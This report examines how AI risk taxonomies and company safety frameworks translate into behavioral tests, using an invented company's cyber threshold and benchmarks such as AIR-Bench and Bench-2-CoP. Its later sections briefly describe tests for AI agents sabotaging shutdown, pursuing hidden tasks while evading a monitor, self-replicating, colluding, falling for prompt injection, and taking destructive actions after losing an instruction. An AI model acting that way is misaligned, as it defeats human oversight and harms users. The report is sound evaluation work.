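# Do AI Risk Taxonomies and Safety Frameworks Turn into Behavioral Tests?

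## How a named risk is meant to become a test

A risk taxonomy lists the kinds of harm that AI could cause, usually in categories and subcategories. Academic groups and international bodies write most of them. A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on how it identifies, tests for and limits severe risks from its own models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. To find out whether a particular model poses one of the dangers in such a document, someone has to run an evaluation, or behavioral test, which gives the model tasks or situations and scores what it does.

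A risk taxonomy is meant to cover every risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sorts risks into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structural risks, and catastrophic and existential risks. The social and structural area includes effects on employment and education, which build up over years and across many products. A test of one model before release is unlikely to detect them. Coverage, the share of a taxonomy's categories with at least one suitable test, is bound to be partial for a list this broad.

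A company's framework sets out whether the company may go on training a model or release it, and with what protections, which is a narrower purpose than a taxonomy's. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve frameworks and finds that the dangers they cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concentrates on the same three, the ones that the main frontier companies track. Employment and education don't appear in METR's table of what the frameworks cover. That is not in itself a failing, since the frameworks are policies on severe harm from single models, but it means that a risk can appear in every taxonomy without being covered by any company's framework. A framework also commits a company in a way that a taxonomy doesn't, so the company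 can break it, though outsiders will only notice if the wording is exact enough.

### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, after working on it with METR, and METR put out a general proposal for such policies later that month. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces how the writer Holden Karnofsky then generalized the idea into the "if-then commitment", which says that if a model has a certain capability, then certain protections must be in place. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about whether catastrophe is near can still agree on such a commitment. Applying it depends on someone being able to tell whether the model has the capability.

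In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signers agreed to assess the risks of their models before deployment, to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to say what they would do if a model reached a threshold. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. They also agreed to publish frameworks.

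Most of the frameworks were first published in February 2025. At the end of 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic (a coding start-up) had one. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA followed in February, as did xAI with a draft, according to the dated list of documents in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). These additions explain why the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled within the year. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and the same twelve in December.

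The count was still twelve developers in September 2026, when Zhu collected every public version. Eight of the twenty Seoul signers had published nothing that METR counts. METR's index page, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six of them as missing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR treats the other two, IBM and Samsung, separately because IBM only summarized its existing governance practices and Samsung's document concerns AI that runs on devices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a July report that graded nine companies, found no published framework at Z.ai (Zhipu's present name), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed in Seoul, but in December 2024 they signed a Chinese industry pledge to assess the safety of models before release.

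The texts, by contrast, have changed a good deal. Anthropic's went from version 1.0 to 3.4 by July 2026, though Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA have never issued a second version. In December 2025, METR found capability thresholds, which a framework needs in order to work, in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had none.

### The chain, with one invented example

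There are several steps between a named risk and a decision about a model, and a company can stop at any of them. The full sequence is risk category, threat model, capability threshold, test, cut-off score, decision and outside check. An invented company, Larkfield, can illustrate what each step requires. It is about to release a new model and worries about cyberattacks on essential services.

A taxonomy might list "cyberattacks on essential services" as a risk category. Nobody can test for it yet, because the category doesn't specify who attacks, what they attack, or what role a model would play.

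Larkfield's next step is a threat model, a specific account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and what the AI contributes. Its staff choose a small criminal gang whose members know ordinary office computers but have never worked with industrial equipment. The gang breaks into a water utility's office network, crosses from there to the machines that run the pumps, stops the pumps and demands a ransom. The gang can already break in and demand money, but it gets stuck trying to cross from the office network to those machines, so a model could matter at that step.

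Larkfield derives a capability threshold from this, which is a described level of ability at which its framework calls for stronger safeguards or another response. Its threshold is that *the model can get a person without industrial expertise from a mid-sized utility's office network to its pump controls.* Google DeepMind's framework describes the same step. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then determines the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for them. Outsiders can seldom check this reasoning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes the thresholds now in use as ad hoc, with limited justification.

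Larkfield cannot test the model on a real utility, so its engineers build twenty simulated networks in a sealed laboratory. Breaching these networks is a proxy task, a safe or simpler task that stands in for the dangerous one. The testers give the model the usual hacking tools, allow it ten attempts at each network, and use a version that has not learned to refuse such requests. This effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. Without it, a model may score low only because the testers did too little to draw out its abilities.

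Larkfield could have chosen another kind of test. Zhang and colleagues name three kinds in use at frontier developers: question-and-answer tests of dangerous knowledge, multistep tasks that the model carries out itself, and human uplift studies. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. For Larkfield, an uplift study would mean giving the model to half of a group of office IT workers and comparing the two halves. The choice matters because the threshold is about helping a person, while the simulated networks test the model alone. A model that can cross a network by itself can very probably help a gang do the same, but one that fails might still be a good adviser to somebody who can do the parts it cannot.

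The cut-off score is the test result, fixed in advance, at which Larkfield will treat the threshold as reached or as ruled out. It decides that two or more breached networks out of twenty mean "reached", and that zero or one means "ruled out". A rule-out is a conclusion that the model lacks the capability, and it always carries some chance of error. If the model could breach one network in five of this type, it would still score zero or one about 7 percent of the time:

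(0.8)²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × (0.8)¹⁹ ≈ 0.07

Larkfield has to decide whether to accept that or build more networks. It might also add a middle band for results too unclear to show that a model is below the threshold, and treat any model in that band as if it had reached the threshold. Anthropic acted on this principle in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold.

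Before the test, Larkfield commits to how the result will decide the release. If the model breaches two or more networks, Larkfield will not release it until new filters have stopped such requests in a second round of tests and the company has tightened security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to copy it. If the model breaches one network or none, Larkfield will release it, and the engineers will repeat the test after the next major upgrade. A named executive signs the decision.

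The last step is an outside check. An independent laboratory gets access to the same version of the model, runs it on five networks that Larkfield has never seen, and publishes whether its results agree with Larkfield's. It also checks whether the executive did what the score required. Without this step, the public has only Larkfield's word for the test, the score and the decision.

### Testable thresholds and what falls short of them

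A testable threshold is one stated together with the test, the test conditions, the cut-off score and the response. Larkfield's threshold qualifies. Readers may disagree with its networks or cut-off score, but they can do so only because Larkfield wrote them down.

If the paper had published the threat model and the threshold but built no networks, it would have named a risk without providing a test for it. Readers might agree that the danger is serious, but no result could count as evidence for or against its presence in the model.

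A missing cut-off score is harder to notice, because the test still produces data. Larkfield tests the model on its twenty networks, reports that it breached three, and concludes that the risk remains acceptable. That may be true, but Larkfield could have drawn the same conclusion if the model had breached seven, and nothing the company had said beforehand would have given outsiders grounds to object.

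A framework can also set a cut-off score without stating a response. Larkfield announces that two breaches mean "reached", and its model has six, but the framework doesn't specify what must happen next. xAI came close to this case. Its December 2025 framework set a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, an honesty benchmark, as its criterion for deployment. Yet the Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that connected a threshold breach to a deployment decision. Zhu records that xAI replaced the number with a qualitative criterion in June 2026.

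METR's comparison gives a first indication of how common complete chains are. Seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon) have capability thresholds, a commitment to proper elicitation, a schedule for evaluations and conditions for halting deployment. That is most of what Larkfield had. But a cut-off score is not among the nine elements that METR lists as common to the frameworks. METR singles out xAI and Magic for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks; Magic set a trigger at 50 percent on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench. Neither company is among the seven, which suggests that the companies with the fullest procedures are not the ones that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

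Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds on the ground that they allow flexibility while the assessment of frontier risks is still young. This is a reasonable defense, since a badly chosen numerical threshold could commit a company to ignoring a danger or reacting to a harmless result. But without a number set in advance, the company decides what a result means after seeing it, when it has a finished model and a reason to release it.

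### Capability and propensity

Larkfield's networks measure capability, or what a model can do when pushed to do its best. To measure propensity, or what a model tends to do when left to act, Larkfield might instead give the same model a routine maintenance job on the office network, leave the route to the pumps open, and count how often the model goes there without being asked.

These two tests need almost opposite conditions. In a capability test, the staff try to get the model to succeed, and one success in ten attempts may be enough to worry about. A propensity test measures how often the model behaves badly in ordinary use, so pushing it toward bad behavior ruins the measurement. A model that recognizes the situation as a test may also behave better than it otherwise would. The results also bear on different threat models. A gang already intends harm, so knowing that the model never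 touches the pumps unprompted offers little reassurance. If Larkfield is worried about the model acting on its own, a capability test can show only that the harm is possible.

Frameworks are mostly based on capability. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise requires signatories to define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and allows them to add propensities. xAI's criterion was an exception because it used a dishonesty rate, which measures propensity.

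### System cards and risk reports

Companies disclose their safety test results mainly in system cards, the reports they publish with their models. In its system card, Larkfield would describe the twenty networks and report that the model breached, say, one of them.

A risk report is a periodic company report that argues from tests and other evidence to an overall level of risk. In version 3.0 of its policy (February 2026), Anthropic committed to publishing one every three to six months. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, Anthropic must do more in these reports than present threat models, evaluation results and safeguards. It must also assess the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is roughly the danger its models add to what competitors' models already pose, and explain why it is continuing development and deployment.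 The reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if it judges that they pose significant risks beyond those of its public models.

For Larkfield, "one network out of twenty" belongs in the system card. The risk report would have to explain how much more likely an attack on a water utility has become, given that score, the filters and the help a gang could get from a rival's model. It would also have to explain why the company released its own model anyway. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained such decisions in a structured way. They also pointed out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

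## Turning lists of risks into test suites, and what stays untested

Company frameworks cover a handful of severe dangers, so someone else usually has to write tests for the other categories in a taxonomy. Several groups have done this, following much the same steps. They define each category closely enough that two readers would agree on what belongs in it. They write prompts or scenarios that invite a model to engage in the behavior, and they set a rule for scoring the responses. Then they run models on the tests and report a score for each category.

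### A loan application as a safety test

The AIR 2024 taxonomy takes its risks directly from eight government regulations from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. It sorts them into four levels: four broad groups, 16 categories, 45 narrower categories and 314 specific risk types. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) provides tests for all 314.

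One of the 45 categories, automated decision-making, includes a risk type for creditworthiness. Zeng and colleagues began with a bare instruction to determine a client's loan eligibility from a credit score and an income. Language models drafted fuller versions and people edited them, usually over two or three rounds. In the final prompt, a bank's AI assistant has to decide on a $50,000 loan for John Doe, who has a credit score of 720, an income of $75,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 30 percent. Each risk type got five to ten such prompts. GPT-4o then rewrote them in uncommon dialects and with appeals to authority, since either change can get past a model's training to refuse. This brought the total to 5,694 prompts, about 18 per risk type.

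A refusal scores 1, a vague or evasive answer scores 0.5, and detailed help scores 0, even if the model adds an ethical disclaimer. GPT-4o does the scoring, with separate instructions for each risk type. Its agreement with human graders reached a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The main result is the refusal rate, the share of prompts that score 1. Among 22 models, all from 2024 or earlier, the rate ranged from 15 percent for DBRX Instruct to 89 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet. The results by category are more informative than the averages. Most models decided on the loan without a warning about using such a decision in real life. The Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20 percent of requests for advice in regulated industries such as medicine and law, although Anthropic's usage policy covered that category.

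Anyone can rerun this test, because the prompts, answers and scores are public. But it has no cut-off score and no action tied to the results, and for some categories it isn't clear that the model should refuse. A bank might, for example, buy a model to sort loan applications. Zeng and colleagues concede that refusing everything may not be ideal, and that their benchmark ignores the human oversight a real system may have. The refusal rate also depends on the company's rules as much as on how dangerous the request is. OpenAI removed military uses from the list of prohibited uses in its usage policy in January 2024, and the newer versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10 percent of the prompts in that category.

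Zeng and colleagues also measured how many of the 45 categories three earlier benchmarks covered. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which combines eight older test sets, covered 32. None of the three tested for automated decisions, discouraging people from taking part in democracy, or discrimination against protected groups. Coverage figures depend on whose list is used, and AIR-Bench covers all 45 categories because its builders wrote it from this list.

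### Secret prompts and grades

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that began with speed tests for machine learning, used fewer categories and far more prompts. Its *AILuminate* benchmark (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, and defines what a chatbot may and may not do for each. For example, an answer may describe the creation or use of indiscriminate weapons, but it may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" their creation.

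Suppliers wrote 24,000 prompts in the voices of two kinds of user. One asks for harmful material outright, and the other knows a few tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. Half the prompts form a practice set for developers. MLCommons keeps the other half, 1,000 per hazard, secret so that nobody can train a model to pass. It also keeps secret which language models judge the answers. Each system gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, based on how it compares with a reference system. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* says that "Very Good" means somewhat better than the reference, and that no system has earned Excellent on either that benchmark or the original.

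The result depends heavily on the definitions. Suppose a model gives detailed financial advice and adds that the user should consult a professional. AILuminate accepts that answer because of the disclaimer, and its graders are told not to check whether the advice is correct. The same answer scores 0 under AIR-Bench's general rule.

Each AILuminate test is one prompt and one answer, so MLCommons excludes hazards that need longer or repeated interactions, and gives bias as an example. Neither type of user in the benchmark is a skilled attacker. Ghosh and colleagues state that the hazard taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". MLCommons has since drafted the separate jailbreak benchmark, which measures resistance to deliberate attempts to get around safeguards. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a workstream on a standard for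 agents.

### One privacy risk followed to a grade

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing company Eticas, goes further toward a result with a stated meaning. It lists 70 risks and takes one, the leakage of personal information, through to a grade. It separates the risk from the ways it can happen. In "disclosure", someone enters personal data while using a model and another party later extracts it. In "memorization", the model repeats personal data from its training.

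The disclosure test checks how often a model reveals an email address as it is shown more examples of a model doing so. GPT-4-0314, a version from March 2023, never revealed one when simply asked, but did in 51 percent of trials after one example and 84 percent after three. Eticas converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The top severity starts at 60 percent for disclosure but at 30 percent for memorization, on the reasoning that a user who typed the data in has some idea of the exposure, while a person whose data was in the training set has none. The grade is based on the worst of the three severities, so it is an E. Averaging the three leak rates would give 45 percent, which hides the fact that the model never revealed an address without an example.

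This is close to a testable threshold, because the test, the conditions and the cut-off score are all written down. But the leak rates come from DecodingTrust, a public benchmark from 2023, so Eticas was grading results that were already known, and it describes the severity bands as a first calibration. The exercise doesn't show that anyone fixed the cut-off before seeing the score. Eticas publishes full thresholds only for this example, because the rest are part of what it sells, so outsiders can't check the method on the other risks. A grade of E also doesn't commit a developer to do anything. Eticas's practice of listing risks it has no test for is worth copying. Its list includes leaks between customers of a shared system, and the entry shows an empty slot where the test would be.

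Galdon Clavell and colleagues report that at least 74 AI risk taxonomies now exist, and complain that almost all of them only name risks. Their comparison includes the MIT AI Risk Repository, which catalogues more than 1,700 risks. The complaint is a bit harsh on the Repository, which doesn't aim to show how to measure each entry. It helps people find risks that a narrower list has missed and gives different groups a shared vocabulary. It becomes misleading only if someone cites a risk's presence there as a sign that a test exists.

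New catalogues of risks keep appearing. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to generate 8,356 scenarios of AI agents going wrong at work, from descriptions of 2,078 job tasks. Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample from their own jobs at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The study didn't run an agent through any of the scenarios. Some could become tests fairly easily, but 21 percent involve the erosion of workers' skills and oversight, the second-largest of the 15 categories. Measuring that erosion would require following workers for months or years.

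### Bench-2-CoP: 194,955 questions against the EU's list

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction in *Bench-2-CoP*, starting with existing benchmarks and checking how much of an official list they cover. The list comes from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show compliance with the AI Act. It has 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills and self-replication, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias and a tendency to hallucinate (present false or unsupported information as fact).

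They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks:

- MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects: 115,700
- BBQ, a test of social bias: 58,492
- CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning: 10,962
- BIG-Bench Hard, difficult reasoning tasks: 6,511
- Humanity's Last Exam, questions written by experts: 2,500
- TruthfulQA, questions that tempt a model into falsehoods: 790

Experts labeled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each tests. Prandi and colleagues compared three language models' labels with the experts' and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Gemini then labeled the whole collection. The Code names four systemic risks but doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to each, so Prandi and colleagues drew up their own mapping and added up the counts.

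| Systemic risk | Count | Share of all questions | Largest part of the count | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination: 104,640 | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving: 642 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | 3,396 | 1.7% | Using capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN capabilities: 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber: 31 |
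| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment: 813 | Evading human oversight: 0 |

Five items on the Code's list got no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, colluding with other AI systems, and conflict or failed coordination with other AI systems. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone can't provide the evidence the Code calls for.

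The abstract gives different figures, with 61.6 percent for hallucination and 31.2 percent for unreliable performance. These are averages over the six benchmarks, in which TruthfulQA's 790 questions weigh as much as MMLU's 115,700. For hallucination, the shares in BIG-Bench Hard, BBQ, CommonsenseQA, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU and TruthfulQA give

(35.8 + 6.9 + 83.0 + 74.1 + 76.6 + 93.4) / 6 ≈ 61.6

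When all the questions are pooled, 53.7 percent are labeled hallucination and 18.6 percent unreliability. Unlike these two, bias has a larger share in the pool (28.9 percent) than on average across benchmarks (17.2 percent), because nearly all the bias questions come from the large BBQ benchmark. The average describes what a typical benchmark concentrates on, while the pooled share describes where most of the questions lie. Neither set of percentages has to add up to 100 because a question can have several labels.

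### How much of this holds up

The 88.2 percent is the least solid figure in the study. Almost all of it consists of questions on hallucination and bias, and a wrong answer to a history question doesn't show that a model is manipulating anyone. The 642 questions on manipulation, persuasion and deception make up 0.3 percent of the collection. Adding the parts can also count a question twice, because Gemini assigned 200,788 propensity labels, more than there are questions, so some questions must have more than one.

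The small shares are also probably too high. Prandi and colleagues note that the 813 misalignment questions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories, using questions from MMLU's philosophy exams. More than half of the CBRN count comes from questions labeled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and 1,852 of these are from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini put the same number of that benchmark's questions under hallucination, and 1,855 under unreliability. It seems to have applied the same set of labels to most of the exam's questions, regardless of their content. Without the harmful-use questions, the CBRN share falls from 1.7 to 0.8 percent.

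Gemini's agreement with human experts is weak evidence that it can recognize questions on CBRN or offensive cyber skills, because the experts labeled few such questions, if any. If Gemini's counts are right, a sample of 597 drawn in this way would contain an average of about 0.15 such questions, so most likely none.

MMLU's public dataset has 14,042 test questions, 1,531 validation questions, 285 development questions and 99,842 auxiliary training questions taken from other datasets. These add up to exactly 115,700, so Prandi and colleagues almost certainly counted the training questions, which are not part of the test on which companies report their scores. The training questions would make up 51 percent of the entire collection. Removing them would change the pooled shares, but the neglected risks would still have small ones. Even if every question counted toward those risks stayed in,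 the shares would rise to at most 3.6 percent for CBRN, 1.7 percent for cyber offence and 0.9 percent for loss of control, and any share that was zero would stay at zero.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out specialized tests of dangerous capabilities. They say they concentrated on the benchmarks developers most commonly disclose, and that confidential evaluations by groups such as METR reinforce their point, since the public can't hold a company to tests it never sees. That is a fair reason to leave out confidential tests, but their own table of benchmarks in use lists SecureBio, a biosecurity test, for both OpenAI and Anthropic. They included BBQ, which the same two companies use, and Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the five companies they reviewed had reported.

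"Zero coverage" thus means that Gemini found no question on a subject in six sets of written questions. Five of the sets are in common use, and none was built to test dangerous capabilities. Tests of the subject may still have existed elsewhere. Self-replication, for example, would be odd to find in a written exam, because the natural way to test it is to give a model a computer and watch what it does.

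The share of questions is also a poor measure of coverage. A thousand extra questions about bias would lower the CBRN share without removing any CBRN tests. Larkfield's twenty simulated networks would have made up 0.01 percent of this collection, yet Larkfield would have learned more about its water-utility threat from them than from the other 194,955 questions together. Counting categories gives a different result. Of the 22 items on the Code's list, 17 have at least one question and 12 have at least a hundred. But counting can't settle whether five questions on autonomy amount to a suitable test, which is a matter of judgment.

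### What newer surveys add

Tests of agents, which can use tools and act over many steps, fill part of the gap. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 benchmarks published up to March 2026 and sorts them by ten kinds of risk. Six of the benchmarks deal mainly with autonomy and control. RepliBench has 86 tasks on the steps of self-replication, such as copying out a model's weights and obtaining computing power. SHADE-Arena gives a model a hidden harmful task to carry out while a monitor watches. A third tests whether models sabotage their own shutdown. Nine other benchmarks cover groups of agents, and several of these look for collusion. So at least three of the five areas where Bench-2-CoP found zero coverage had dedicated tests by early 2026, and RepliBench and SHADE-Arena date from 2025. Automated AI research is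 not one of the ten kinds of risk.

The only risk without its own benchmark is robustness, which includes whether an agent behaves equally safely when the same request is worded differently. However, Li and colleagues warn that the counts for the other risks overstate how well the tests cover them. Seven benchmarks address an agent's memory, and the six devoted to it all test what happens when an attacker corrupts what the agent remembers or looks up. None tests a more ordinary failure, in which an agent's working memory fills up and its summary of what has happened so far drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Real agents have taken destructive actions after this happened. The three benchmarks on risks to an agent's surroundings all deal with physical hazards to or from robots, mostly in the home, so they do little to test for damage to digital systems.

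Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, classified 210 safety benchmarks by how well each risk was understood before testing. In 170 of them, the builders tested for a known failure, usually with fixed prompts. Another 33 were designed to find new forms of a known problem, five to test for problems already documented in other branches of machine learning, and two to find failures that nobody had predicted. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks manually and treat the exact numbers as indicative, but the imbalance is far too large for a few disputed cases to change the picture. Full coverage of a taxonomy would not correct this imbalance, because a taxonomy lists risks that somebody has already thought of. Builders stated which risks they had left out for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

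### A test with the right name

Even where a test exists, its score can measure less than its name suggests. The weapons prompts in AILuminate, for example, measure whether a chatbot refuses a single request from someone who isn't very skilled at prompting. A model could refuse all thousand prompts and still be able to help an attacker who finds a way around the refusals. Most companies' frameworks set thresholds for that underlying ability, so a perfect refusal score can't rule out that a model has crossed one. A bad score doesn't prove danger either. AIR-Bench's general rule gives a 0 to detailed instructions for a harmful act, whether or not they would work.

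How often a failure would occur in real use is a separate matter again. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real conversations that touch on the subject. They tried this for Claude 3 Haiku, with refusal rates from AIR-Bench and conversation shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot exchanges:

Sexual content: (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0090

Self-harm: (1 − 0.978) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.000011

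The refusal rates, 85 and 98 percent, look fairly similar, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. (Yu and colleagues report 0.0012 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from their inputs.) The estimate assumes that models fail on ordinary requests as often as on AIR-Bench's provocative ones, which is doubtful. It also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm may matter more than many about sex. Of the 210 benchmarks, 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 included a principled reason for where the lines fall.

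Two tests of the same risk can also disagree completely. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, test for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or web page. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reportedly fell for every attack in the AgentDojo sample and none in the InjecAgent sample. Across all four benchmarks, the model rankings agreed no more than chance would predict.

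The AgentDojo result may reflect a scoring error. Li and colleagues attribute it to a real weakness of capable agents, which they say follow every instruction they meet, including the attacker's. But they calculated the attack rate as one minus a "security" score, and misreading the direction of that score would produce the same odd pattern. Grok 4.20, the least safe model on two of the other benchmarks, ranks as the safest on AgentDojo. If the direction were reversed, AgentDojo's ranking would agree moderately with that of ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target, and the finding of no agreement would be weaker. Whichever explanation is right, a reader learns very little from the bare statement that a company has "tested for prompt injection".

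An agent can even score well on a safety test because it lacks the skill to do harm. WASP, a prompt-injection benchmark for web agents, found that attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but that agents often couldn't finish what the attacker wanted. The paper calls this "security by incompetence". A more capable model with the same tendencies would do worse on the test and more damage in use. To tell safety from lack of skill, testers have to measure how well an agent does ordinary work as well as how safely it behaves, but 24 of the 40 agent benchmarks measure only safety.

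## How safety frameworks word their thresholds

A refusal score can't show whether a model has a dangerous ability, so the companies' frameworks have to define the abilities that matter. Most do this in a sentence or two of ordinary English.

Biological and chemical weapons are the best subject for a comparison, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all written thresholds for them. A comparison on cyberattacks would leave out Anthropic, whose *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for them. That policy, at version 3.4 since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is version 2, from April of that year. The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI describe texts from 2025, and xAI has since revised its framework.

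| Company and text | Threshold | Test named? | Cut-off score? | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No | No | Keep or improve existing protections | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help to novices, beyond what 2021 tools offer, that enables them to create known threats | In outline | Set in advance, no figure given | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
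| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | "Early warning" tests, in general terms | An "alert threshold", no figure given | Tighter security, and a safety case before release | A company governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | Spread of known medium-impact weapons to people of low or moderate skill | No | No | No release if uplift is significant; development stops if the model would uniquely enable the harm | Senior leaders |
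| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to restricted questions about such weapons | A set of restricted questions | Under 1 in 20 answered | A condition of release | "Risk owners" for each area |

Only xAI's row has a published number. Unlike the thresholds in the other four rows, it measures how often the model answers forbidden questions, not how much those answers would help someone build a weapon.

The other thresholds sound alike but differ in their baselines, so two companies could run the same uplift study on the same model with different control groups and disagree about whether it had crossed the line. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That baseline is fixed, so help that people could already get from a rival's chatbot still counts toward the threshold. Anthropic gives no baseline for ordinary chemical and biological weapons.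 For novel ones, its baseline is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023.

The protections in Anthropic's plan have been active since May 2025, and the company promises to maintain or improve them. They include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, access controls, and security for the model's weights. If Anthropic found that its next model had crossed the threshold for ordinary weapons, its stated plan wouldn't require any new safeguard. The finding would mainly affect what Anthropic writes in its next risk report. If a model crossed the threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic would extend the same protections to a wider set of uses and share the most worrying routes to such weapons with policymakers.

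### OpenAI's unpublished cut-off scores

OpenAI has two threshold levels, High and Critical. The biological threshold in the table is High. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention.

As written, OpenAI's framework comes closer than Anthropic's to a testable threshold. Each covered model goes through a set of automated tests before release, and OpenAI decides beforehand what score on each test would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. The framework outlines the biological tests, which cover five stages from the idea for a weapon to its release. Under the framework, testers use the strongest settings, the best available software around the model, and a version that almost never refuses.

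OpenAI's rewritten Preparedness Framework sets thresholds without giving figures for them, so outsiders can't tell where they are. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows the companies' safety practices, notes in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests.

Even if a model's results cross the line, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, judges whether the model has reached the threshold. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of attacks by human experts. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

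OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, gives a reason for this arrangement. Some tests can help rule out a capability, but a high score on them doesn't establish that the model has it. For example, someone who fails a simple virology exam probably can't help build a weapon, but someone who passes may or may not be able to. The cut-off score is therefore useful mostly when a model scores below it. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The company describes this cautious practice as something it has done, not as a rule it will follow.

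The governance framework also shows how loosely the thresholds are tied to an amount of harm. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The dollar figure is at least a hundred times lower, but the threshold for helping novices with biological weapons has the same wording in both documents. If OpenAI had derived the threshold from the amount of harm, the wording would probably differ. OpenAI also calls its cyber tiers "measurable thresholds", but describes them only in words, such as "reasonably hardened targets".

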